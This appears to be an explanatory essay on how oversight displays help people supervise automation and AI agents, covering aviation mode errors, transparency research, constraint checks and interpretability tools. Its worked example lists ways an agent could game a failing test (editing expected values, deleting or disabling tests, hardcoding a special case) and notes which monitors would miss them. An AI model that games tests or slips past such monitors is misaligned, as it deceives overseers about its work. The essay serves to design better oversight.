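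The pilots were busy correcting a badly aligned turn. Their navigation screen mapped their horizontal position but had no equivalent picture of their height above the ground, and this difference may have helped keep their attention on the turn. Both were new to the A320, with about 160 and 60 hours on it. They communicated poorly and left out required checks, and the aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground. The investigators said they could not demonstrate that the layout of the controls had caused the accident. The crash is good evidence that people can confuse modes and then overlook the result, but it can't show that a better display would have prevented it.

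### Making the mode hard to mistake

The certification conditions listed by the FAA already required the cockpit to indicate the active mode and any armed mode, meaning one the pilot has set to take over later. The position of a button did not count as an acceptable indication. The A320's small label shows that a display can name the mode and still be easy to misread.

A better rule is to show the mode, the target with its unit, and the actual result together, and to make the modes easy to tell apart without reading their labels. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* called for similar changes: the descent target on the main flight display, ordinary units in the window, clearer differences between the symbols for the two modes, and a study of how to show vertical position as effectively as the map showed horizontal position.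 The FAA notes that the window later gained two zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appears as "-3300".

The two extra zeros help a pilot who looks at the window and knows what a normal rate is. A display could go further by converting the target into the other unit. For a ground speed $v_g$ and a descent angle $\gamma$, the rate of descent is

$$v_z = v_g \tan\gamma.$$

At 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet a minute, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 990 feet a minute. Descending at 3,300 feet a minute requires an angle of about 11 degrees, which matches the investigators' estimate for the final path. A pilot who wanted 3.3 degrees would have a good chance of noticing a reading of 11 degrees, whichever of the two mistakes had produced it.

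The display should show the target value that the autopilot received, not the one set on the knob. In incidents at Air Inter in September 1992, a single faulty panel showed the pilots one value and sent the autopilot another. A display that repeated the panel's number would have wrongly confirmed that the autopilot had received it.

### Three levels of transparency

An overseer can see from the mode and target what the automation is trying to do, but not why it chose this action or what it predicts will happen. Jessie Chen and colleagues organised this information in the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. They developed it for people who work with military robots and software agents. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes its use with a robot in an infantry squad, an agent that coordinates several robots for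 one person, and an agent that recommends plans.

The model has three levels, and designers normally add each one to those before it. The messages below are for an imaginary ship that steers itself and is about to avoid a ferry:

| Level | What it adds | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current action, goal and plan | "Turning right from 030° to 070°. Will return to 030° after the ferry has passed." |
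| 2 | Reasoning | "The ferry is crossing from the right, so this ship has to give way." |
| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | "Expected to pass 1.0 nautical mile behind the ferry at 14:32. Likely range 0.7 to 1.3, if the ferry keeps its course." |

The first message lets an overseer check that the ship is turning to 070°. The third gives a prediction that the overseer can compare with what happens. If the expected distance drops to 0.4 nautical miles while the ship is turning, either the ferry has changed course or the automation has miscalculated. The third message can also include the limit of the automation's authority, for instance by stating that the system will call the officer if the distance falls below 0.5 nautical miles.

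Software in a rule-based automated system can report which rule produced an action, such as a turn. An AI agent's explanation of its action calls for more caution because it is a self-report, and the agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the decision.

### Evidence from control rooms and reviews

Some of the most realistic evidence comes from nuclear control rooms. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two made component-level automation visible, such as controllers, protections and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold). This appeared to help the crews' performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had dedicated displays, and the benefit did not appear.

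Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that transparency will help with automation that behaves more like an agent. Their third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way the display presented it, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Crews may already have known what an automatic procedure would do next because they knew the procedure, but they would have been less likely to guess that an interlock was blocking a pump.

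van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the effects varied with the task and the type of agent. A trend of this kind does not give the size of the benefit. Rajabiyazdi tried to estimate it for task performance in a 2023 thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*. One of her meta-analyses pooled ten studies and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. That result doesn't show that transparency has no effect. There could be a real benefit in some tasks that is too uneven to produce a clear average across ten studies.

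The evidence for the SAT model itself is also mixed. Chen and colleagues regard it as an effective tool. Skraaning and colleagues sorted the results by outcome and were less impressed:

- Performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but in other cases it did not follow the predicted pattern across the levels.
- Differences in workload were mostly weak and not statistically significant. One study found large effects, but only on some of the dimensions it measured.
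- Trust sometimes rose convincingly, and sometimes only in particular blocks of trials.
- Situation awareness improved slightly in one study and not at all in another.

They also found that designers had interpreted the levels differently, so the same kind of information could belong to different levels in different displays. A disappointing result might therefore reflect a poor display rather than a fault in the model. They concluded it was too early to call the model validated.

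### Better performance without better detection

None of those outcomes directly measures whether people notice that the automation has failed. People can perform better overall while catching fewer failures. Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right, and testers compare an ordinary display with two more transparent ones. The numbers are invented:

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
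|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 85 |
| Transparent and persuasive | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| Transparent and easy to check | 86 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 95 |

The persuasive display improves the total by 5 decisions because people stop questioning the advice. They would probably also report more trust and less workload. But it would be the worst of the three displays for an overseer, because it removes every chance of catching an error.

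Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied people who used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation. In the first experiment, telling people beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered made them follow its advice more often, and their performance improved. Following advice more often is useful when the aid is usually right, but the resulting improvement does not show that people became better at spotting bad advice.

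*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used a more relevant measure, how accurately people used an automated aid, which depends on both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Higher transparency improved this accuracy, and people also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. Feedback intended to help people adjust their trust did not improve accuracy. An overseer would still need to know separately how often people accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice.

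Skraaning and Jamieson's first two experiments offer some indirect support for the idea that showing what component automation is doing helps operators detect its failures, because it lets them see influences that would otherwise be hidden. But the experiments showed a gain in crews' general performance, which doesn't establish that crews noticed a larger share of automation failures. The case for showing modes, targets and limits therefore rests more on accidents and on the argument that people can't check what they can't see than on a measured gain in detection.

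### When more information slows or persuades people

One objection to transparency is that it gives overseers more to read. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret the display of a collision-avoidance system at four levels of transparency. More information improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning. The project had developed the display through observations and interviews with 11 navigators and workshops with 5 (van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*), so a careless layout probably did not cause the delay.

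The navigators' result seems to conflict with the faster decisions in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, but the difference in tasks may explain this. A good explanation can save people the effort of working out for themselves whether to accept advice. The navigators had to understand a whole traffic situation, and the reasoning gave them more to take in. Whether a delay matters also depends on the time available. Ships often have several minutes to avoid each other, but the Strasbourg crew had less than one minute to notice their descent and pull up.

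*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) compared the effects of extra information with and without a recommendation from the system. People examined the information more closely when there was no recommendation, but it made their decisions more accurate only when there was one. This counts against removing recommendations to make people think for themselves.

The other objection is that an explanation can persuade people to accept bad advice. Pharmer and colleagues found that transparency can increase compliance, and in the air traffic experiment at Delft, people accepted a good deal of wrong advice even with a display that could reveal the error. The display therefore needs to show an independent check beside the reasoning, such as the ferry's own broadcast position. If a radar fault put the ferry in the wrong place, the system could produce both an unnecessary turn and a sensible explanation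 for it.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara's review of the research for Australia's defence science organisation, found that the highest level of transparency was not always the best. A reasonable design would keep the mode, target and margin always visible, show the projected outcome as a picture, and let the overseer call up the reasoning behind a decision. The experiments have not compared this arrangement with others, so a designer would still have to test it.

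### Showing projected outcomes and confidence

People can compare a line with a limit faster than they can read a forecast. For the ship, the display could draw the expected track and the closest distance to the ferry. For the flight into Strasbourg, it could have drawn the path ahead and the height of the ground beneath it. At 3,300 feet a minute, an aircraft at 5,000 feet reaches the height of the crash site, 2,620 feet, in

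$$\frac{5000 - 2620}{3300} \approx 0.72 \text{ minutes},$$

or 43 seconds. At the normal 800 feet a minute it would take about three minutes, by which time the aircraft would have travelled well beyond the mountain. A projected path turns a wrong number into a line that runs into the ground.

Projections are uncertain, so the display should draw a range as well as a single line and state the assumption behind it. The ship's range of 0.7 to 1.3 nautical miles, for example, holds only if the ferry doesn't turn. Bhaskara found conflicting results on whether showing uncertainty makes a system seem more or less usable. That is a reason to test how the range is drawn, but the display should still include it, because overseers who see only the central estimate can't judge whether the margin is safe.

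A stated confidence helps only if it matches what happens. If a system gives 80 percent ranges, about 80 of every 100 outcomes should fall inside them. With 100 independent projections, chance alone would usually put the number inside between 72 and 88. If only 55 fell inside, the ranges would be too narrow, and the display should not label them 80 percent until someone has corrected them.

This check covers only the conditions in which the system made those projections. A collision-avoidance system with a good record in open water may give equally narrow ranges in a crowded harbour, where it has no record. The display should therefore also show whether anyone has checked the system's forecasts in conditions like the current ones. With an AI agent, it is often unclear which past tasks are similar enough to the current one for the comparison to be useful. If an agent reports that it is 90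 percent sure a software repair works, an overseer can compare many such reports with test results, but may learn little from them about the first repair to an unfamiliar program.

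## Finding something to display when the system has no specified structure

The displays for tanks, aircraft and ships depend on someone having written down how things should behave. Nobody can do this fully for a learned system, which undermines the argument designers use to decide what a display must contain.

### Where the broken-constraint argument fails

Under Vicente and Rasmussen's argument for power plants, a display must represent the "complete set" of constraints that matter to the plant's goals, because nobody knows beforehand which one a fault will break. If the display omits a constraint, operators may miss any fault that breaks it.

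A trained language model does obey exact internal relations, because each layer of the network calculates its output from earlier ones by a fixed formula. But these relations hold just as well when the model writes a false summary as when it writes a true one. A leak changes the structure of a tank, whereas a false summary comes from an unchanged model. To detect the error from the inside, engineers would need relations that hold only when the model does what people want, and they have no complete list of those. (Some internal values may still be informative, which is a separate question.)

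Vicente and Rasmussen mention a program by Davis that troubleshoots digital circuits without a list of known faults. It computes what each part should produce and checks for a mismatch with the actual output. This is possible because a circuit has a specification. With a language model, people can make this comparison only on tasks where they can get the right answer another way.

The surroundings in which an AI agent acts are different, because people built most of them and know many of their rules:

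| Step in the argument | Inside the model | In the agent's surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Known relations hold during proper operation | Fails, because the relations engineers can state hold in every run, good or bad | Holds for file permissions, account balances and similar rules |
| A fault breaks at least one of them | Fails | Holds for some faults: paying a bill twice upsets a balance, but buying the wrong product does not |
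| The overseer needs every variable in a relation to see it break | Still true, but of little use without the relations | Holds |
| Nobody knows beforehand which relation will break | Holds | Holds |
| The display must cover all of them | Impossible | Possible for the known rules, which may not cover every kind of harm |

A designer can therefore still use constraints to reveal an agent's mistakes, including some that nobody foresaw, but can no longer be sure that every fault will show up on the display. If the display shows nothing wrong, the overseer knows only that the agent has passed the displayed checks.

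### Separating the agent from the things it works on

In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) use Herbert Simon's analogy of an ant on a beach to explain what belongs in an abstraction hierarchy. The ant's path looks complicated largely because the beach is uneven. In the hierarchy, the analyst describes the beach and leaves the ant's behaviour to other methods. For an AI agent, the beach is the files, accounts and websites it can reach.

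Analysts have disagreed about whether people and automation belong in the hierarchy. Naikar and colleagues would include them if workers have to reason about them, but would show only what they can do and whether they are available. For an agent, the hierarchy would include its tools, permissions and remaining budget, but not the steps it takes.

*On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* (2007) built separate hierarchies for a camera and its automated components. The results suggested that modeling the automation separately can provide useful information that an analysis of control tasks alone would normally miss. But a camera's engineers know what its automatic functions consist of. An analyst who applied this method to a learned system could describe the tools around the model but would have no specified functions to enter for the model itself.

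A designer who can't describe the model can use constraints of its surroundings, requirements that the user states, and statistical norms from past runs.

### Constraints in the surroundings

Several kinds of constraint exist whichever model the agent uses:

- Permissions limit which files, accounts or websites the agent may use.
- Budgets limit money, time or the number of actions.
- Accounting identities are sums that must agree, such as payments and the change in a bank balance.
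- Some results are easy to reproduce, such as a calculation that another program can run again.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists budgets and provenance (a record of where things came from) among the controls for delegated work. It leaves open whether a claim that the work is complete is true, lawful and independently checkable. It presents these controls for evaluation and does not claim that current systems fully implement them.

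An accounting identity works much like the tank's mass balance. If an account starts the day with $B_0$ and the agent makes payments $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, with no other transactions, the closing balance should be

$$B_1 = B_0 - \sum_i p_i.$$

Suppose the account starts with £10,000 and the agent reports payments of £1,200, £850 and £400. The balance should be £7,550, but the bank shows £7,150. The missing £400 equals the last payment, so the agent may have made it twice. The overseer can notice the discrepancy even if nobody predicted duplicate payments. But the identity does not include the recipients, so it would still hold if the agent had sent the £850 to the wrong company.

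The display has to take the closing balance from the bank, not the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is a solution only if that person can see into the loop independently, and that current agents determine what they show of their processing.

Some permissions need a different display because software already enforces them. If the operating system blocks every change outside one folder, a count of such changes will always be zero, so the overseer learns nothing from it. A count of blocked attempts would be more useful, since an agent that has tried six times to open the payroll files may have misunderstood its task.

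### Requirements that the user states

Permissions and balances don't describe what a particular user wants. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) notes that people often give agents high-level prompts that leave many aspects of the task unspecified. It cites studies in which language models made important design choices in charts without the user noticing. If someone asks for a chart of monthly sales, for example, the model might leave out returned goods. The chart would still meet every stated requirement, and the user might never ask how returns were handled.

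The agent's range of tasks affects how much a designer can specify in advance. Naikar and colleagues describe a scale by Rasmussen and others that runs from power plants, which are governed by natural laws, to public websites, where each user has a different purpose. Hospitals and offices are in the middle, because policies, laws and the intentions of staff shape what happens there. A hierarchy for a public website is very difficult or impossible to construct except in very general terms. A general-purpose agent is close to the website end of the scale. An agent that only processes one company's invoices is nearer the middle, because the designer can use the company's payment rules. An agent with a narrower job is therefore easier to monitor.

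For a more open task, the user can turn the request into statements that someone could later find to be false. For example, "improve the report" is too vague to check this way, but the user could specify that "the report is under ten pages and the figures are unchanged." The agent can suggest the list, but the user should approve it before work starts, because an agent that misread the request could write requirements that match its mistake. The software should then prevent the agent from editing the list. Researchers have tried requirement checklists with users, but their results mainly concern how to present an agent's actions.

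### An agent that fixes a failing test

Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run part of a larger one and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose an online shop should take 10 percent off orders of £100 or more, but its program takes off £10 instead. An order of £100 costs £90 either way, so the test for that amount passes. The test for £200 fails because the program charges £190 instead of £180. The shop's other 239 tests pass.

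A user asks an agent to fix the failing test and allows it to change only files in the pricing folder, which contains the pricing program and its tests. The designer can display five constraints:

| Constraint | Measurement | How a breach appears |
|---|---|---|
| Only files in the pricing folder change | A separate program compares every file with a copy made before the run | The changed file's name appears outside a box that stands for the folder |
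| The tests stay the same | The same program compares the test files line by line | The old and new lines appear side by side |
| The failing test now passes | Another computer runs it again on a copy of the finished files | "Re-run: failed" appears next to "Agent reports: passed" |
| All 240 tests run and pass | The second computer counts the passes | A bar stops short of a mark at 240 |
| Orders of £100 or more cost 90 percent of their value | A separate program asks for the price of 20 different orders | Dots lie off a line that shows the correct prices |

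The agent must not be able to alter the programs that make these measurements. The user also has to supply the discount rule, because "fix the failing test" doesn't include it. The value of stating it becomes clear from the different ways in which an agent could respond to the request:

| What the agent does | Constraints that it breaks |
|---|---|
| Replaces £10 with 10 percent | None |
| Changes the price that the test expects from £180 to £190 | Unchanged tests, discount rule |
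| Deletes the failing test | Unchanged tests, passing test, count of 240, discount rule |
| Turns the test off in a settings file elsewhere | Folder limit, passing test, count of 240, discount rule |
| Adds an instruction to charge £180 for any order of exactly £200 | Discount rule |
| Repairs the discount but breaks the calculation of refunds, which no test covers | None |

The special instruction for £200 orders makes the failing test pass and satisfies the other three checks on files and tests, but a £300 order still costs £290 instead of £270. Only the discount rule reveals this error. None of the five constraints detects the broken refunds. A sixth constraint on refunds would, but the designer would first have to think of refunds, and the agent could have damaged something else.

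A breach is not always a mistake by the agent. If the shop had changed its discount and nobody had updated the test, changing the expected price would be the right fix. The display should therefore show the old and new lines so that the overseer can judge the change.

### Comparing a run with earlier runs

Where nobody has stated a rule, a designer can show whether a run is unusual. Suppose an agent's past repairs took an average of 40 tool calls, where each call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a test. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs vary around that average, is 12 calls. The distance of a run of $x$ calls from the average is then

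$$z = \frac{x - 40}{12}$$

standard deviations. A run of 82 calls has a $z$ of 3.5. If the counts followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, a run at least this long would happen by chance about once in 4,300 runs. Real counts may include a few very long runs for difficult tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. The overseer has a good reason to look at this run, but it might turn out to be a careful repair of a hard problem.

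Suppose the agent adds the special instruction for £200 orders and finishes in 41 calls. This is only 0.08 standard deviations above the average, so the run looks ordinary. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a warning at 41 calls would flag almost half of all runs. Such shortcuts may even take fewer calls than proper repairs.

A statistical norm can reveal a harmful run only if the harm changes the measured quantity. The number of edits to test files would probably be more informative than the number of tool calls, since most repairs shouldn't require editing tests. But if the agent had changed tests in a third of its earlier repairs and nobody had noticed, the display would show such changes as normal.

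Mixing different tasks also hides unusual runs. The average of 40 could come from equal numbers of small repairs that average 30 calls and large ones that average 50, each with a standard deviation of about 6.6. A small repair that takes 50 calls is then 3 standard deviations above the average for small repairs, but only 0.8 above the average for all repairs. Using a separate norm for each type of task would reveal the unusual run, provided that someone can classify the tasks and has enough runs of each type.

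The order of an agent's actions is a poor norm because it can vary between sound runs. Naikar and colleagues cite Kinsley, Sharit and Vicente, who compared processes that have fixed physical flows to factories where operators choose the order of jobs and the route of each part. An agent may similarly read a file before or after it runs a test, so a display that treated the usual order as a constraint would report many sound runs as faults.

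### When the baseline no longer fits

The average and standard deviation of past runs form a baseline, and it can become wrong without any fault in the display. Suppose the designer sets a warning at 76 calls, which is 3 standard deviations above the original average. The table assumes a normal distribution:

| Change | New average and standard deviation | Effect of the old warning |
|---|---|---|
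| None | 40 and 12 | About 1 run in 740 triggers it |
| An updated model needs fewer steps | 20 and 6 | A run of 50 calls is 5 standard deviations above the new average and triggers nothing |
| An updated model checks its work more often | 70 and 12 | About 31 percent of runs trigger it |
| The same model receives harder tasks | 70 and 12 | About 31 percent of runs trigger it |

The two cases with an average of 70 look identical on a chart of tool calls. Testers can tell them apart by running the agent on a fixed set of tasks, with the same tools, after every update. If the number of calls rises on these tasks too, the model has probably changed. If it rises only in real work, that work has probably become harder.

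Starting a new baseline after each update avoids comparing two different models, but it takes time to become reliable. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $n$ independent runs, the typical error in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 12 calls, the standard error of the average is 4 calls after 9 runs and 1 call after 144. The display should show the model's version and the number of runs behind the baseline, so that overseers don't rely on an average of only nine runs. If the model is updated every few weeks, a rarely used agent may never have enough runs on one version for a good baseline.

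A rolling baseline, which uses only the most recent runs, adapts automatically but can hide a gradual change. Suppose the agent's average number of calls rises by one every ten runs, doubling from 40 to 80 over 400 runs. An average of the last 50 runs would lag only about 2.5 calls behind, so the trend wouldn't make any single run look unusual. Plotting the rolling average next to the original baseline would make the rise obvious.

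Constraints in the agent's surroundings stay the same when the model changes. For example, the bank balance has to agree with the payments whichever model made them. But if an update gives the agent a new tool, such as email, the agent can cause harm in places the existing checks don't cover. The designer should review the constraints whenever the agent's tools or permissions change.

### Ambulances and other work governed by intentions

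Long before AI agents, researchers asked whether an abstraction hierarchy could describe work that depends on people's intentions. Bennett and Flach found in their review that such work had received little attention. Wong, Sallis and O'Hare studied the question in *The ecological approach to interface design* (1998) because the method had proved useful for physical processes, but its value for decisions in human activities was unclear.

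In *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains*, Wong (1997) tried the method on an ambulance dispatch centre. The top level of the hierarchy was the goal of sending ambulances to medical emergencies. Below it were the priorities of dispatching within three minutes and disrupting other work as little as possible. Lower levels covered processes such as taking calls and planning, functions such as finding the nearest available ambulance, and objects such as jobs and stations.

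Wong then imagined using this hierarchy during a major incident and concluded that it would give a dispatcher very little guidance. The hierarchy shows how taking calls relates to dispatching, but after a train crash the dispatcher needs to know which ambulances are free and where they are. Wong's explanation was that plant operators look for faults in the system they control, while a dispatcher responds to events outside the dispatch centre. A map of the region showing the emergencies, the vehicles and what each vehicle is doing would be more useful. Army commanders already mark their intentions on such maps by drawing objectives to capture and lines that the enemy must not cross.

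This was a thought exercise by one researcher, Wong, who also wondered whether he had drawn the hierarchy incorrectly. Many of its entries, such as recording a call and assessing the need, describe what dispatchers do, so he had mostly mapped the worker (the ant, in Simon's analogy) rather than the environment. Even so, he doubted that adding the location and status of all 42 ambulances would help a dispatcher choose which ones to send.

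Naikar and colleagues describe another analysis of emergency services, which separates the emergencies from the resources for dealing with them. The hierarchy then includes the outside events that Wong found missing. The same division suits an AI agent. One part of the display can show the work, such as the shop's prices and tests, and another can show the agent's tools, permissions and remaining budget. This division still doesn't identify the best action, but an overseer who mainly has to notice problems needs less help choosing one than a dispatcher does.

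### Mapping the agent's goals

*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) applies ecological interface design to AI agents. Simões-Marques worries that users can't follow what an agent is doing, and that its fluent answers may lead them to overestimate how well they understand and control it. He proposes replacing the progress bar with a live map of how the agent has divided its goal into smaller ones. The map has four levels and omits physical function, one of the five levels that Vicente and Rasmussen found useful for process control.

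The following table applies his levels to the pricing repair, next to what a description of the work domain would contain:

| Level | Map of the agent's goals | Description of the work domain |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The user's aim: make the pricing test pass | Customers pay the correct price |
| Abstract function | The agent's plan: find the cause, edit the program, run the tests | The price equals the order's value minus the discount |
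| Generalized function | The tools it uses to search, edit and test | Calculating prices, applying discounts, issuing refunds |
| Physical form | The commands it runs and the data it sends | The files, their locations and contents |

The work domain describes whether the price is correct, whatever the agent intended, while the map of goals describes the agent's own view of how one step serves another, such as how "edit the program" serves "make the pricing test pass". If the agent adds the special instruction for £200 orders, it can mark every step complete and the map will show no error. An overseer still needs the dots for other orders to find the mistake.

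The map of goals can also help a person review the agent's plan before it acts. Simões-Marques suggests checkpoints at which the agent presents its interpretation of the task and waits for a person to approve it. An overseer could then stop an agent that plans to "correct the expected price in the test". How much this helps depends on how detailed and accurate the plan is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single action. For example, "correct the discount calculation" would describe both the proper repair and the special instruction.

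Simões-Marques also wants the display to show the agent's uncertainty and the lines of reasoning it did not pursue. He calls this a core component of ecological interface design, although it is not one of Vicente and Rasmussen's three principles. He expects such displays to make people more vigilant and to reveal early when an agent has drifted from the user's intention, but he reports no experiment that tests either claim. The favourable results from power plants and water tanks don't substitute for such tests, because instruments could detect when the relations shown on those displays were broken.

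*Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, from research at Delft, separates the automation from the work domain and gives the automation and the human operator the same representation of the domain's constraints. For the pricing repair, the agent and the overseer would both receive the five constraints before work began. The agent could use them to plan its repair, and the overseer would know what the plan had to satisfy. But an agent given the discount rule can break it anyway, so separate programs would still have to check the result.

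## Displaying the internal state of a learned model

Checks on files and accounts reveal a breach only after the agent has acted, and they don't show what happened inside the model beforehand. Engineers who run a model can also look inside it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Engineers can record all the activations, but none has a label, so displaying them directly would be of little use. Researchers have developed several ways to turn them into something a person can read.

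### What each kind of reading shows

| Reading | What the overseer sees | How software computes it | What a wrong reading looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance map | Colour over the parts of a picture or text that affected the answer | It estimates how the answer's score would change if each part changed slightly | Strong colour on something the model does not rely on |
| Probe score | A number or line for one concept, such as "tampering with tests" | A small classifier, trained on activations from labelled examples, scores the current activations | A high score because the text merely mentions tests |
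| Feature display | A named feature, with the passages that activate it most | A second network splits the activations into many parts, few of them active at once | A name that fits those passages but not the others |
| Influence graph | Boxes for features, joined by arrows up to the answer | It estimates how much each active feature contributed to later ones | A convincing path that leaves out activity nobody has named |

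The simplest importance map uses the derivative $\partial y / \partial x_i$, where $y$ is the model's score for its answer and $x_i$ is the brightness of one pixel. A large derivative means that a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. The map can miss important pixels if the model is already so certain that small changes to them don't affect the score.

A probe combines the activations $h$ into a single score,

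$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose engineers train a probe on 500 runs in which an agent tampered with tests and 500 in which it didn't. The overseer of the pricing repair could then see a line that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as the agent changes the expected price from £180 to £190. The 0.9 is not a 90 percent chance of tampering, because half the training runs contained tampering and real runs seldom do. At a base rate of 1 percent, even a well-calibrated probe's 0.9 would mean a chance of about 8 percent. A probe may also pick up information that is present in the activations but that the model does not use.

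Feature displays don't require anyone to choose the concept beforehand. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a tool called SAEfarer and apply it to a model that sorts news articles into four categories. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each token's 768 activations from 6,144 parts, with only 8 active for any one token. Each part is a feature, and one of them responds to sports statistics. Its page contains:

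- passages from articles, with a coloured line under the tokens that activate the feature
- a histogram of how strongly it responds across articles
- a grid that compares the model's categories with the correct ones for those articles
- a box where the user can type new text and see whether the feature responds.

Nobody can study 6,144 such pages, so the tool ranks the features. A user can ask, for example, which features are most closely associated with science articles that the model wrongly sorted under business.

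An influence graph shows how features affect one another for one particular input. The width of an arrow typically depends on the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the estimated effect of a small change in that feature on the later one. For the pricing program, a graph might link a feature for discounts to one for subtraction and then to the answer £180. This graph could explain the answer for a £200 order but be wrong for a £300 order, where the model may use other features.

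### Why a feature's name is a hypothesis

Training produces features without names, so a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate a feature most and suggests what they have in common.

Suppose the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly are all about refunds, so someone names it "refunds". Of the 1,000 passages that activate it, 300 are about refunds and 700 contain other negative amounts, such as discounts. The name fits all 20 passages on the screen but only 30 percent of those that activate the feature. If the collection contains 600 passages about refunds, the feature also misses half of them, so the agent may be handling a refund even when the feature is inactive. The screen would have revealed the first problem if it had also shown passages that activate the feature weakly or moderately. To find the second, someone has to collect passages about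 refunds and check which ones activate the feature.

*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a user who, while exploring features related to superheroes, tested a nearby feature on new text. The feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules, so "heroes" would have been a poor name for it.

The passages can also mislead. Five PhD students who tried SAEfarer often asked to see whole articles, because a token's activations depend on text outside the displayed snippet. A feature might respond differently to a snippet copied into the test box than it had in the article. Some features had no clear interpretation. One student thought the tool was good but limited by the autoencoder's quality. The features depend partly on the designers' choices, and Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other autoencoder sizes and other limits on how many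 features can be active.

Even perfect names would leave some activity unexplained, because the autoencoder rebuilds the activations only approximately. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version of $h$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average, the unexplained share is

$$u = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

With $u = 0.2$, a fifth of the variation belongs to no feature on the display. That fifth might be noise or might include the fault the overseer is looking for.

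*Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested whether practitioners understood features better from ordinary sentences or from a structured notation. It used only features with accurate descriptions in both forms, so it did not test how people respond to wrong ones. For an overseer, it would be more useful to know how often people notice that a description is wrong.

### Accurate workings and a large mistake

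An accurate display of a model's workings can still fail to help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula.

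In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom without accounting for this imbalance, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who couldn't ($p = 0.003$). A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. When the apartment had two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction in either experiment.

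Seeing a short formula helped people guess what the model would predict. But a display that teaches people how a model works may not help them notice when it has gone wrong, because these are apparently different skills.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people shown the formula in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual apartments to some people, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Designers could mark unusual inputs prominently and let overseers form a view before they see how the model works.

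The participants were members of the public, not trained overseers. The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. The evidence that the model overvalued it is that the formula had an obvious defect and that people without a model gave lower estimates.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Experts also overlook faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six common problems the researchers had built into the exercise, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6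 out of 7.

One of the problems was a spike at age 38. The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, as careless software might do with missing values. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything wrong. One participant saw the spike, couldn't explain it and accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly.

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether they would notice nonsensical charts. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. Overall, only 18 percent of participants rated its readiness as low.

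The study had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show that the charts made anyone worse. Some of the planted problems would be hard to find by any method. The study shows most clearly that confidence in a chart is a poor guide to whether someone has understood it. People also read one tool's charts more accurately and with less effort than the other's.

### Looking for an unknown false cue

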